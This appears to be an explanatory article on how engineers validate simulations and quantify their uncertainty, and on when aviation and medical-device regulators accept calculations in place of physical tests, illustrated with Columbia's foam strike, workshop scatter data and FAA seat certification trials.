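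Newer "scale-resolving" methods compute the larger eddies directly, which takes much more computation. Some do this everywhere except near the surface (wall-modelled simulation), and others switch to RANS there (hybrid simulation). Aerospace America, the AIAA's magazine, reported that several organisations used such methods to predict maximum lift accurately at the 2022 workshop, and that including the wind tunnel's walls in the simulation mattered. The High Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024) gives the scatter in lift coefficient near maximum lift at the fifth round, where scatter means about 3.5 standard deviations. For comparison, a wing of this type with slats and flaps extended reaches a lift coefficient of around 2.5.

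| Configuration | RANS | Hybrid | Wall-modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing with slats | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Slats and flaps | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Slats, flaps and engine housings | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The newer methods clearly agree better among themselves near stall, but adding the flaps made every method less accurate. At a low angle of attack, on the full landing configuration, the newer methods agreed less well than RANS, with a scatter of 0.17 for wall-modelled methods and 0.26 for hybrid methods, compared with 0.10 for RANS. The organisers wrote that some scatter always appears when teams use different codes and models, and that "it's not going away over time".

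Agreement between programs also doesn't prove that their answer is right. In a separate exercise on a plain wing, the well-converged RANS programs that shared a turbulence model all gave a lift coefficient between 1.076 and 1.080. The wall-modelled results clustered around two values, 1.02 and 1.08. There were no wind-tunnel data for this case, so nobody could tell which cluster was right, or whether the RANS teams had agreed on a wrong answer.

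NASA's goal was to predict maximum lift as accurately as certification flight tests measure it, and its researchers aimed to come within 5 per cent. In May 2025 it gathered specialists to judge the progress. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports a consensus that wall-modelled simulation had improved substantially. The participants also named many gaps. The programs still predict poorly where smooth flow turns turbulent and where air separates from the flaps, setting up a mesh still takes an expert, and different codes implement the method differently, which makes verification hard.

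The most important gap is that nobody had yet used the method to make a true prediction for a realistic high-lift shape that was not already in use for validation. The workshops are also no longer really blind. Since the 2022 round, teams have met online for about a year beforehand to share preliminary results, and the organisers of the fifth round listed some of the wind-tunnel data as provided ten months in advance. Rumsey points out that the meetings help teams learn faster and catch mistakes early, which for research is worth the loss of blindness. But the good results since then mostly show how well specialists can reproduce a familiar wing, while a manufacturer needs to know how well they can predict a new one. Coleman and colleagues conclude that the methods can answer specific questions about real aircraft but cannot yet serve as the basis for certification.

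The AIAA scheduled an eighth drag workshop for June 2026, with a working group to study why the solutions disagree. The Drag Prediction Workshop's *AVIATION 2024 Touch Base* (2024) explains that the group is needed because the solutions agreed until the aircraft's nose began to pitch up, and then spread apart.

### Beyond the tested range

A model's validation domain is the range of conditions in which engineers have compared it with measurements. These comparisons give them evidence of how large the model's errors are within that range, but different physics may matter outside it. Airflow changes at stall, for example, so a model's accuracy at low angles of attack is little evidence that it will be accurate there. Machine learning does not remove this limit. Rumsey notes that turbulence models built with it have so far tended to work only for flows very similar to those in their training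 data.

The best-known case of a model used outside its domain comes from the space shuttle Columbia. About 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Its constants came from tests with small projectiles, and engineers normally used it for bits of ice.

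The test pieces had a volume of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers assumed that the foam measured 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as much. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report put the true ratio at about 400. For debris of a given shape, density and speed, the depth that Crater calculates is proportional to the debris's width. A piece with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as wide, so the calculated hole is 7.4 times as deep. No test had shown whether the tiles behave that way.

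The result was alarming because the calculated hole was deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted it because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests and did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. But the tests that showed the overestimate had used small projectiles. The board accepted that Crater erred on the safe side within its tested limits, but considered its precision beyond them unknown.

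The fatal damage was to the front edge of the wing, where the foam had hit carbon panels rather than tiles. The engineers' only method for assessing these panels was based on ice impacts, and it predicted that ice would break through at angles above 15 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that foam could strike at up to 21 degrees without breaking through, but they had no tests with large pieces of foam to support this. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. When investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at a carbon panel, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

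A better formula might not have saved the crew. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which might have let them observe the wing instead of extrapolating, but managers did not pursue the requests. The engineers also knew that they were far outside the test data. They gave both volumes, 1,920 and 3 cubic inches, on one of their slides, but in the last line, under a title that said the test data indicated "conservatism".

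## How do they put a number on what they do not know?

When engineers applied Crater to a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than any test piece, they had no figure for how far off the result might be. Uncertainty quantification is meant to supply that figure. Engineers do it well for inputs whose variation they have measured, but much less well when the equations themselves may be wrong.

### Variation and ignorance

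Titanium varies from batch to batch, and studying it more won't make the batches identical. Engineers call this variation aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin for a game of dice. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. For example, the engine casing behind the bracket has a definite stiffness, which the engineer may not know but could measure.

The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 review of how US laboratories assess nuclear weapons, shows why the difference between random variation and lack of knowledge matters. Suppose loose manufacturing causes 10 per cent of devices of some type to fail. Fitting two where one is needed raises the chance that at least one works to 99 per cent. Now suppose the devices are practically identical, but analysts are unsure about a property of the material and see a 10 per cent chance that every device will fail. A second device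 would not help, because it would fail whenever the first one did.

Confusing the two can make a weak analysis look precise. Say the computed stress in the bracket is 780 megapascals, against a yield stress of 860. The engineer is unsure of five things, such as the stiffness of the casing and of the bolts, and each could raise or lower the stress by up to 20 megapascals. If all five raise it by the full amount, the stress reaches 880 and the bracket yields.

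The engineer knows only that the stress lies between 680 and 880. The five unknowns are fixed features of the engine, and nobody has evidence that some values are more likely than others or that the five are unrelated. If an analyst treated them as random and independent, with every value in each range equally likely, their effects would nearly always partly cancel, and the calculated chance of exceeding 860 would be only about 1 in 3,800. That figure comes entirely from the analyst's assumptions, and if those assumptions are wrong, every bracket on every engine of that type could yield.

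### Running the model many times

For inputs whose variation engineers have measured, the usual method is Monte Carlo sampling:

1. Draw a random value for each input from its measured distribution, such as a strength for the titanium and an angle for the pull.
2. Run the model with those values and record the result.
3. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.
4. Read off the spread. If 30 of 1,000 simulated brackets yield, about 3 per cent of real ones should, provided that the model and the distributions are right.

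The result depends heavily on the analysts' choices about inputs. The National Academies' committee found that the weapons laboratories had treated every value in an input's range as equally likely, and questioned what the shape of the resulting curve meant. It added that varying more inputs would almost certainly widen the curve.

Engineers need a separate method for quantities they know only as a range. *An Overview of QMU at Sandia* (Miller, 2015) describes how Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three US weapons laboratories, uses two loops for this. The outer loop picks one possible value for each poorly known quantity. The inner loop holds those values fixed, samples the variation from unit to unit, and produces a complete curve of results. The outer loop then picks new values, and the inner loop produces another curve.

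For the bracket, each curve would show how the stress varies from one bracket to the next, given one possible casing. The outer edges of the bundle of curves form a probability box. An engineer might read from it that between 0 and 15 per cent of brackets will yield, but could not tell where in that range the true figure lies. A single percentage would not be justified when inputs are known only as ranges.

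In Miller's worked example, a measure of a component's performance must be at least 9. The best estimate is that 99.5 per cent of units will exceed 9.35, which would meet the requirement. But once the analysts allow for what they do not know, they can be 95 per cent confident only that 99.5 per cent of units will exceed 8.97, so they have not shown that the component meets the requirement.

Two loops take a lot of computing. If each run takes an hour, a hundred outer rounds of a thousand runs each would take one machine more than eleven years.

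### Why 59 runs can be enough

Nuclear engineers often use a rule that needs far fewer runs. In one of their main calculations, they have to show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below a temperature limit if the reactor lost its cooling water. In the United States, that limit is 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C). Analysts used to make these calculations deliberately pessimistic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item C-4* describes preparations for a regulation that would let them use a realistic model and add a statistical uncertainty. The commission adopted that regulation in 1988.

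The shortcut comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks. The engineer runs the model 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and takes the highest temperature. The engineer can then be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of all possible outcomes lie below it.

To see why, let T be the temperature that exactly 95 per cent of outcomes stay below. Nobody knows T, but the probabilities are simple:

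chance that one run stays below T = 0.95
chance that all n runs stay below T = 0.95ⁿ
chance that at least one run reaches T = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If at least one run reaches T, the highest run does too, so it is a valid upper bound for 95 per cent of outcomes. The chance of this is 0.949 with 58 runs, just below the required 0.95, and 0.9515 with 59.

The calculation doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs or the shape of the distribution, so 59 runs are enough for three inputs or three hundred. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* (2019), a paper from Sandia, attributes the rule's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

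The rule gives a crude bound. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tried it on a bell curve, where the exact answer is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The rule gave 2.313, which they count as 40.6 per cent too high. If the mean were 900 °C and the standard deviation 50, the engineer would report 1,016 °C instead of 982. The bound also changes from one set of 59 runs to the next, so an analyst who dislikes the first result might run another 59 and keep the lower maximum. That reduces the confidence from 95 per cent to about 90, and keeping the lowest of five maxima reduces it to 78. Taking the second-highest of 93 runs gives a steadier bound and meets the same 95 per cent standard.

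The runs must also be independent draws from the right distributions, and the analyst may not discard runs that crash, since those might have given the highest temperatures. Above all, the model has to be right. If it always gives temperatures 100 degrees too low, the bound will also be 100 degrees too low, and even 59,000 runs would not correct it. At Sleipner A, the wall broke under 65 metres of water, although the faulty formula gave a limit of 120. Sampling small variations in the strength of the concrete would only have produced a narrow band around 120.

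### Margins for what the analysis leaves out

A much older approach is to make the structure stronger than the calculation requires. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires designers of large aircraft to multiply the limit load, the highest load they expect in service, by a factor of safety of 1.5 unless a rule specifies otherwise. A fitting that may have to carry 100 kilonewtons in flight must therefore hold 150 without breaking.

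*The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) begins its history of the safety factor in the 1920s, when designers distributed the loads over a wing without considering aerodynamics. Calculations have improved greatly since then, and engineers have often asked whether aircraft still need so much extra strength. Muller and Schmid (1978), who reviewed the question for the US Air Force, concluded that some factor would remain necessary because it covers so many contingencies. Its great advantage over sampling is that the extra strength also protects against mistakes nobody thought to include.

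Design errors can still use up the whole safety margin, as they did on Sleipner A, which was also supposed to have a factor of 1.5. The factor also does not determine how likely failure is. Suppose that the average strength of a part is 1.5 times the average load, and that both follow bell curves. If each has a standard deviation of 5 per cent of its average, the load will exceed the strength about once in 70 million cases. If the standard deviations are 15 per cent, it will do so about once in 31. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, therefore recommend choosing the factors after studying how much loads and strengths vary. The current US rules for small aeroplanes, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, go some way towards this by requiring a special factor for parts whose critical design values are uncertain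 or whose manufacture varies appreciably.

The US weapons laboratories have not set off a nuclear weapon underground since September 1992, yet every year they must assess whether the stockpile still works. Since 2001 they have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU, which compares the margin with the uncertainty. At each critical stage of the explosion, some quantity has to exceed a threshold. The margin M is the best estimate of that quantity minus the best estimate of the threshold. The uncertainty U is how far the quantity might fall below its estimate, plus how far the threshold might lie above its estimate. If M/U is greater than 1, even the lowest credible value of the quantity exceeds the highest credible threshold.

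The same calculation works for the bracket, with the yield stress as the upper limit. If the computed stress is 700 megapascals but could be as high as 900, the margin below the yield stress of 860 is 160 and the uncertainty is at least 200. The ratio of margin to uncertainty is at most 0.8, so the engineer has not shown that the bracket is safe.

The National Academies' committee called QMU "sound and valuable" but objected to treating the ratio as conclusive. The laboratories had no agreed definition of U. If the standard deviation in the bracket example were 100 megapascals, M/U would be 1.6 for an analyst who sets U at one standard deviation and 0.8 for one who uses two. Analysts who rely on the ratio also assume that no value will be worse than the worst credible one, though a distribution may have a long tail. The committee also found that the laboratories mostly tested how their programs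 responded to changes in the inputs, and in practice did not estimate the mesh error. For some of the physics they did not understand in detail, they used four adjustable numbers, or "knobs", fitted partly to old nuclear tests.

In *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2006), Sandia's own specialists Pilch, Trucano and Helton had already warned against relying on the ratio. They argued that it hides how analysts arrived at the uncertainty, and that decisions should also take account of judgement and missing knowledge. By 2015 Sandia had a better, more exact formulation, which Miller presents as consistent with the committee's advice. Under it, analysts ask whether they are, say, 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of units will meet the requirement, and define M and U so that a ratio above 1 means yes. By contrast, in the simple screening version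 that Miller also describes, U is one standard deviation, so a ratio of 1 means that an estimated 84 per cent of units pass and about one in six fails.

The new wording answers the complaint that nobody could say what the ratio meant. It does much less to resolve the problems with the knobs and the mesh, because the stated confidence covers only the uncertainties analysts included. Miller lists incomplete physics and unfinished mesh refinement among the additional uncertainties of computed results.

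### Errors in the equations

Sampling can't reveal an error in the model's equations, because every run uses the same ones. The National Academies' committee considered comparison with experiments the only way to measure such an error, but it saw no clear way to work out how large the error would be in an experiment nobody has done yet. Someone has to judge whether the new case is similar enough to those already tested.

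Denham (2022), in *Framework for Estimating Performance and Associated Uncertainty for Modified Aircraft Configurations*, shows that uncertainty bounds set for one aircraft can fail badly when the aircraft is modified. Denham adjusted a model of a NASA research aircraft to fit flight data and set bounds that should contain 95 per cent of the data. The flight data were simulated, so Denham could change the aircraft and see whether the bounds still held. With 10 per cent more mass, evenly distributed, the bounds contained 94 per cent of the new data. When the extra mass also shifted the centre of gravity, they contained 77 per cent. With a deliberately unrealistic distribution of mass, they contained about 20 per cent.

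Part of the trouble was that calibrating the model to the original aircraft's data narrowed the bounds, but the model's fit to the modified aircraft did not improve as much. When Denham used the unadjusted model, its wider bounds contained 98 per cent of the data for the shifted centre of gravity.

Since sampling takes so many runs, engineers often train a fast machine-learning substitute, or surrogate, on a limited number of simulations and sample that instead. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, insist that engineering use requires a number for the uncertainty as well as accurate predictions. Engineers can test that number by holding back some simulations and counting how many fall inside the surrogate's 95 per cent bands. But passing this test shows only that the surrogate matches the simulation, including any error in the simulation's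 equations. The count is also of little use for judging designs unlike those in the training set, just as Denham's 94 per cent for the evenly loaded aircraft did not predict the 20 per cent that followed.

### Error bars that are too narrow

Most simulations have too few comparisons with reality to show whether their error bars are accurate. Physical constants are a better test because scientists have measured them repeatedly and can check the earlier error bars against later values.

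*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published in 1986) describes Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. It was wrong by 0.6 per cent, three times the standard deviation, because Millikan used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. According to Overcoming Bias, a blog that summarises the study's figures, 7 per cent of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their ranges, when only 2 per cent should have. In seven other sets of measurements, between 7 and 57 per cent fell outside.

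Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. Bailey took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty. The results for seven physical constants, including the speed of light, were poor:

| Difference between two measurements | Expected from a bell curve | Found for physical constants |
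|---|---|---|
| More than 2 combined uncertainties | 4.6% | 22% |
| More than 5 combined uncertainties | 0.00006% | 7.8% |

A band would have to extend 7.2 combined uncertainties either way, instead of the usual 2, to cover 95 per cent of these differences. This casts doubt on any calculation that depends on the far end of a bell curve, such as the failure rate of 1 in 70 million for the part with a factor of 1.5. That rate is also far too small to check by testing.

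Most of the causes Bailey describes are things no one had thought to include. At the particle accelerator LEP, stray current from nearby railway lines disturbed the magnetic field for years before anyone noticed. At the US standards institute NIST, a ring that held radioactive samples in place slowly slipped over 35 years, which made several measured half-lives wrong.

Engineers set many of their input ranges by expert judgement, which has a similar bias. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials and finds them overwhelmingly overconfident, although two minutes of training helped significantly. These officials were not estimating loads or stresses, so the size of the effect may not carry over to engineers.

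Some laboratories do get their error bars nearly right when they compare physical standards, such as length and mass. When Bailey looked only at the six national laboratories that had reported the most of these comparisons, large disagreements were much rarer. But in chemical analysis, such as measuring the mercury in salmon, the same six laboratories disagreed by large amounts far more often than their error bars implied.

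## When will a regulator accept a calculation in place of a test?

Regulators must decide whether to rely on a calculation whose error bars may be too narrow. Aviation regulators mostly accept a calculation when the product closely resembles one that has already passed physical tests. Manufacturers would like to do much more certification by analysis, which means using calculations in place of some tests to show that an aircraft meets a rule.

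### Approving the result, not the program

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no list of approved simulation programs. Digital Engineering's *Live from CAASE* reports a 2018 talk by Patrick Safarian, an FAA specialist in fatigue and damage, who said the agency "approves the data, not the analytical technique". The only software it approves is what flies on the aircraft.

A company therefore has to show each time that the program's inputs and assumptions suit the product, rather than rely on a single approval of the program. Pellettiere and Moorcroft (2023), in *M&S Issues in the FAA*, advise engineers to state which quantity the model can predict, for which product and under which conditions, instead of claiming that they "have a validated model". Similarly, a standard from ASTM (2023) describes finite element analysis as a generally reliable way to find the loads inside aircraft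 structures, but still calls for verification and validation of each model.

For the strength of large aircraft, the governing rule is 14 CFR 25.307, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proof of structure*. It allows structural analysis only for structures of a kind for which experience has shown the method to be reliable. In all other cases the manufacturer must carry out tests. According to the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), a guide to the rule, its basic intent has not changed since the early 1940s. The guide sorts structures into three categories:

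| Structure | Usual evidence |
|---|---|
| New: the design or material differs significantly from anything tested, or earlier tests do not support the analysis | Analysis, plus new strength tests up to the ultimate load |
| Similar new: the design and material are comparable to a tested one | Analysis validated by earlier tests, plus limited new tests |
| Derivative: the design, material and stress levels are nearly identical to a tested one | Analysis validated by earlier tests |

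If a manufacturer makes an aircraft heavier and thickens some parts to match, but keeps the same materials and layout, the earlier tests may be enough. If it changes the spacing of the wing ribs, it may need new tests. The manufacturer has to justify the category it claims by comparing loads, materials and geometry, and by stating how far the new stresses exceed the tested ones. A jet engine bracket with an unfamiliar shape would count as new under these definitions, no matter how good the program that analysed it was.

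### What the accepted calculations rest on

Many airliners carry an internet antenna on the roof under a streamlined cover, called a fairing or radome. The cover disturbs the air and could make the aircraft shake. Companies have certified large antenna installations by analysis since the early 2000s, on the Airbus A330-200 and the Boeing 737-8 among others, according to *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* by Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues.

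The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its terms in *Vibration and Buffeting* (2024). Normally, a company must show through flight tests that the aircraft is free from excessive vibration up to its top speed in a dive. If a design change involves a fairing, the company may instead use computational fluid dynamics (CFD) to show that the change does not affect the result of the original flight tests. It can also compare the fairing with approved ones, or extrapolate from flight tests at lower speeds.

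The calculation still depends on measurements. The company must compare the program's results with flight or wind-tunnel data for a similar fairing on a similar aircraft, at speeds up to the dive speed. If the flow around that fairing has no shock waves or separated air, the company must also test the program on a shape that produces them. Otherwise, a program that could not predict a shock wave would pass. EASA also wants to agree on the test cases in advance, which makes it harder for the company to pick cases that favor its program.

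Whatever method a company uses, it has to check more than the part it has added, because a fairing can cause trouble elsewhere on the aircraft. PaxEx.Aero's *Loose ELT antenna impacts 2Ku deployments* (2018) reports that vortices from the radome on certain A330s and A340s shook the antenna of the emergency locator transmitter. Inspectors found loose antennas and cracks in the fuselage skin.

Aircraft seats have to pass a crash test, in which a sled carrying the seat and a dummy suddenly changes speed. The seat must stay attached to the floor, and the compression in the dummy's lower spine must not exceed 1,500 pounds. The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018) allows a company to use simulation to choose the most critical version of a seat for testing, and to get approval for certain changes to a seat that has already passed.

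Under the guidance, computed peak loads should generally agree with the test to within 10 per cent. The guidance does not accept a test of a four-legged seat as validation for a model of a three-legged one, or a comparison with another validated model in place of a test. It also says that a model compared only with tests in which nothing broke gives little confidence that it can predict breakage. The simulated dummies need their own measurements, and the Joint Advanced Materials and Structures Center of Excellence (2022) lists 53 sled tests on a rigid seat for this purpose.

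The FAA also lowers the allowed spine load to account for scatter in the tests. Repeated tests of the same type of cushion vary by about 125 pounds either way, a range of 250 pounds. Treating that range as six standard deviations gives a standard deviation of about 42 pounds. On a bell curve, 95 per cent of values lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so the highest acceptable result is

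1,500 − 1.645 × 42 ≈ 1,430 pounds

If the model gave 1,350 pounds where the test gave 1,400, the company must also subtract the 50-pound underestimate, so later simulations may not exceed 1,380 pounds. If the model overestimated the load by 50 pounds, the company gets no extra allowance.

Several seat makers have asked the FAA to approve their general procedures for simulation, and some have run trial projects in which they also carried out the tests. Pellettiere and Moorcroft report that in one trial that went wrong, three teams used the same company manual to model the same seat. Their results for a critical quantity were 60, 85 and 115 per cent of the allowed limit, so one team would have failed a seat that the other two would have passed.

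In another trial, the simulation predicted that the seat would stay attached to the floor, but it broke loose in the test. The simulation's mesh of the floor fitting had been too coarse. The company argued that its process had worked because the test caught the problem. The FAA rightly disagreed, since the company was asking to use the process without that test.

A third company predicted 95 per cent of a limit where the test gave 50 per cent, again because of the mesh. It then proposed a new standard mesh size because it gave a result close to the test, and never checked whether the results converged. Another applicant reported a simulated spine load of 1,450 pounds, within 50 pounds of the measured 1,405. But the FAA had supplied three test results, and the simulated load was 11 per cent above the lowest, 1,305 pounds.

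No unsafe seat was approved through these projects. Pellettiere and Moorcroft also report that the FAA has approved small projects case by case and that several companies were close to getting broad manuals approved.

### When nobody can run the full test

Sometimes a full test is impossible, and the calculation has to cover conditions beyond those measured. When Boeing wanted to certify a composite fuselage, the FAA needed to know whether passengers would survive hitting the ground hard. Safarian described a drop test, with real luggage on board, at a facility that was not tall enough to reach the specified 30 feet per second. The fuselage hit the ground at 22 feet per second, and the measurements matched the simulation.

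Energy rises with the square of speed, so the specified impact has about 86 per cent more energy than the tested one. This extrapolation is far smaller than the one from ice fragments to Columbia's piece of foam, but the match at 22 feet per second cannot rule out a type of damage that begins only at 25. Safarian believes engineers can learn much more from a well-validated analysis than from a test, but does not expect analysis ever to be the only method.

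Nuclear plants are the extreme case, because engineers can't safely drain the cooling water from a working power station to see whether the fuel overheats. Bekemeyer and colleagues note that certification by analysis is already common in the nuclear industry because tests are so dangerous and expensive. The calculations of fuel temperature rest on experiments with electrically heated rods and scaled-down plants. In one such plant, the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor in Idaho, operators deliberately let cooling water escape. Its thermal output was 50 megawatts, less than a fiftieth of a large power reactor's. Engineers then use the programs that reproduce such experiments to predict what would happen in a much bigger plant, so they must also justify the change of scale.

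### How much evidence does a medical device need?

Under aviation rules, whether a calculation can replace a test depends mostly on how similar the product is to one already tested. For medical devices, ASME's standard V&V 40, published in 2018, starts from the decision the model will inform. The US Food and Drug Administration built much of its 2023 guidance for device makers around that standard, and has since proposed similar steps for AI models that supply evidence about drugs.

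Suppose a company makes the metal stem of a hip implant in five sizes and has to show that none will break from repeated loading. Testing every size to five million load cycles would take a long time, so it wants to simulate all five and test only the weakest. The thinnest stem is not necessarily the weakest, because a larger stem may have a longer neck, which gives the load more leverage. The procedure has six steps:

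1. State the question. Will every size survive five million cycles at the required load?
2. Define the context of use. The model will calculate the peak stress in each size, and the company will test the size with the highest stress.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. The influence here is moderate, because a physical test follows. The consequences are serious, because a patient with a broken stem needs another operation.
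4. Set credibility goals to match that risk. The standard lists 13 factors, including the quality of the software, the mesh error, the accuracy of the inputs, the quality of the comparison tests and their relevance to the context of use. For each one, the company decides how thorough it has to be.
5. Gather the evidence. The company refines the mesh until the stresses settle, then attaches strain gauges to two of the stems and compares the measured strains with the computed ones.
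6. Judge whether the evidence meets the goals. If it does not, the company can collect more, improve the model or give it a smaller part in the decision.

Suppose the two highest computed stresses are 420 and 400 megapascals, a difference of 5 per cent. If the model underestimates the stress by 10 per cent for every size, the ranking is still right and the company still tests the weakest stem. But if strain gauges show that the model is 6 per cent low for one size and 2 per cent low for another, its error varies between sizes by nearly as much as the gap between the top two, so the company should test both.

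If the company wanted to skip the physical test, the model's influence would be high, and so would the model risk. The model would have to predict the actual stress and the number of cycles to failure, and a constant error of 10 per cent could make a stem that would break appear safe. Even if the program and the mesh were exactly the same as before, the company would need much stronger evidence, probably including results from stems it had loaded until they broke.

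The main weakness of V&V 40 is that it does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given risk. The company proposes the goals and has an interest in rating the model's influence as low, so the regulator has to judge those ratings as well as the results. In aviation, *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) similarly calls for applicants to assess a helicopter simulation's influence, predictability and credibility.

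### Does a popular program deserve more trust?

Willem Doeland, a structures specialist at EASA, told Keith Button of Aerospace America that the agency has neither the knowledge to inspect every line of a simulation program nor the resources to acquire that knowledge. It has therefore pushed software developers to set their own quality assurance standards. Doeland also argued that programs used by many aerospace companies are probably well vetted, because their many users would have found any problems. Software that a company writes for itself has fewer users and is more likely to contain undiscovered bugs.

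This argument is reasonable for mistakes in common features that produce visibly strange results, but much weaker for rare errors. Suppose a fault makes the computed stress 10 per cent too low in one analysis out of 10,000. If engineers around the world run 100,000 analyses a year, the fault affects ten of them, and all ten results look ordinary. An engineer will notice the error only by comparing the result with a measurement or an independent calculation, so adding more users does not help if none of them makes that comparison.

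Companies that use the same program also share its errors, so two companies that get the same answer from it have not really checked each other. A program's popularity is no evidence that its user has built a good model. The analysts of Sleipner A, for example, built a flawed model in NASTRAN, one of the best-known finite element programs.

The FAA's position is safer. Pellettiere and Moorcroft state that using a well-established technique does not guarantee a valid result. In practice EASA does not rely on popularity alone either, since its terms for fairings require validation whichever program a company uses. Wide use of a program can justify spending less time looking for bugs in its code, but the results still need to be compared with measurements.

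### Replacing more of the flight tests

Tests carry risks, and a calculation can make them safer. In April 2011 Gulfstream was testing its new G650 business jet at Roswell, New Mexico. To let the jet use short runways, the company wanted a low take-off safety speed, which is the speed an aircraft needs to climb away safely if an engine fails when it is too late to stop. The aircraft lifted off with one engine set to idle, the outer part of its right wing stalled, and the wingtip hit the runway. The jet slid into a concrete structure and burned, killing the two pilots and two engineers on board.

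Button quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that Gulfstream had not validated its target speeds with "a simulation or physics-based dynamic analysis". Such an analysis could have shown that the pilot could not safely take off at the target speed.

The crash is better evidence for calculating before a test than for replacing the test, although supporters of certification by analysis cite it. The flight went wrong near stall, where CFD is still unreliable. For flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing apart, EASA already expects both calculation and testing. *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026) explains that manufacturers show compliance by analysis supported by test evidence. They need a sufficient analytical understanding before they fly, and they raise the speed gradually. Full CFD takes too much computing, so the standard practice is to calculate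 the air forces with a simplified method and correct it with validated data.

*A Guide for Aircraft Certification by Analysis*, which NASA sponsored in 2021, discusses how simulation could take over more of this work. Juan Alonso of Stanford University, who co-wrote it, told Button that for many required conditions the models are not accurate enough to replace flight tests, and that nobody knows the models' margin of error. Rob Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for commercial aircraft, hoped analysis could eventually replace half of the flight-test conditions.

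Alonso would want simulations to show that an aircraft meets a safety limit at least 99.9999 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning as the 59-run rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 million runs with random inputs. Alonso says that simulating a whole aircraft in cruise takes two to four hours on 500 processor cores, so the runs would take roughly 700 to 1,400 years on those cores. But flight tests can't show a failure rate that low either. Alonso's other standard, that a simulation should be as good as the flight test it replaces, is more realistic.

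Progress in 2026 has been piecemeal. In September EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, published *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL*. It describes how piloted simulator tests can replace some or all of the flight tests of how a vertical take-off aircraft handles, including after failures and in rough air. EASA has been slower with *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), its general memorandum on simulating the structures of large aircraft. It put the memorandum out for consultation in July 2020, and Garcia's 2026 slides still link to the proposed version. The slides also list AI surrogate models among future developments.

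The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is working on the missing measurements. In its *VPH-DRIVE* project, supported by Airbus, engineers simulate flaps and other movable wing surfaces and test them on a new rig to validate methods that manufacturers could later use for certification.

The most direct test of this approach will come in January 2027. In July 2025 specialists from Boeing, Airbus, DLR and NASA published a challenge problem in which teams must certify an antenna fairing on NASA's Common Research Model, the reference airliner from the drag workshops. The fairing is about 3 metres long and 1.2 metres wide. Each team calculates the air pressure on it in conditions from cruise to a dive at Mach 0.96, then the forces at its nine attachment points. The team then divides the strength of each joint by the load on it to get the reserve factor, which must be at least 1. It must also estimate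 the total uncertainty and explain its method in detail.

Regulators already accept simpler methods for such fairings, and a bird strike usually determines how strong the structure must be. Bekemeyer and colleagues chose the case to prepare for harder ones. They ask teams to estimate the errors in the equations, including at flight conditions for which there are no measurements, but they leave out mesh error because they say good practice for controlling it already exists. The seat trials, in which two companies had unexpected trouble with their meshes, are a reason to be less confident that such practice is enough, although crash simulations are a different kind of problem.

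Bekemeyer and colleagues also report that manufacturers usually concentrate on validating the finished aircraft, and much less on measuring the errors of the models behind it. They add that few have applied full uncertainty methods to problems of industrial size, and that it is unclear how far test data from one aircraft can support a model of the next. When the team published the problem, no one had made a firm commitment to collect new measurements for it.

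They deliberately left open how much confidence a regulator should require. The law requires a level of safety equivalent to that of the present process, which relies heavily on tests and contains many uncertainties that nobody has quantified. Decades of safe flying show that this process works, but they don't provide a figure that a simulation would have to match.

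## What does a physical test settle, and what does it leave open?

In one of the largest physical tests for certification, engineers bend the wings of a complete airliner under one and a half times the highest load they ever expect it to meet. Such a test can expose a mistake in a calculation within seconds, but it provides little evidence of how often an aircraft will fail over decades of service.

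### Bending a wing until it breaks

An aircraft has to carry the limit load, the highest expected in service, without lasting damage. It must also hold the ultimate load, 1.5 times as high, for a few seconds without breaking. In Button's example, a wing that may meet 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g) in flight has to survive 3.75 g in the test.

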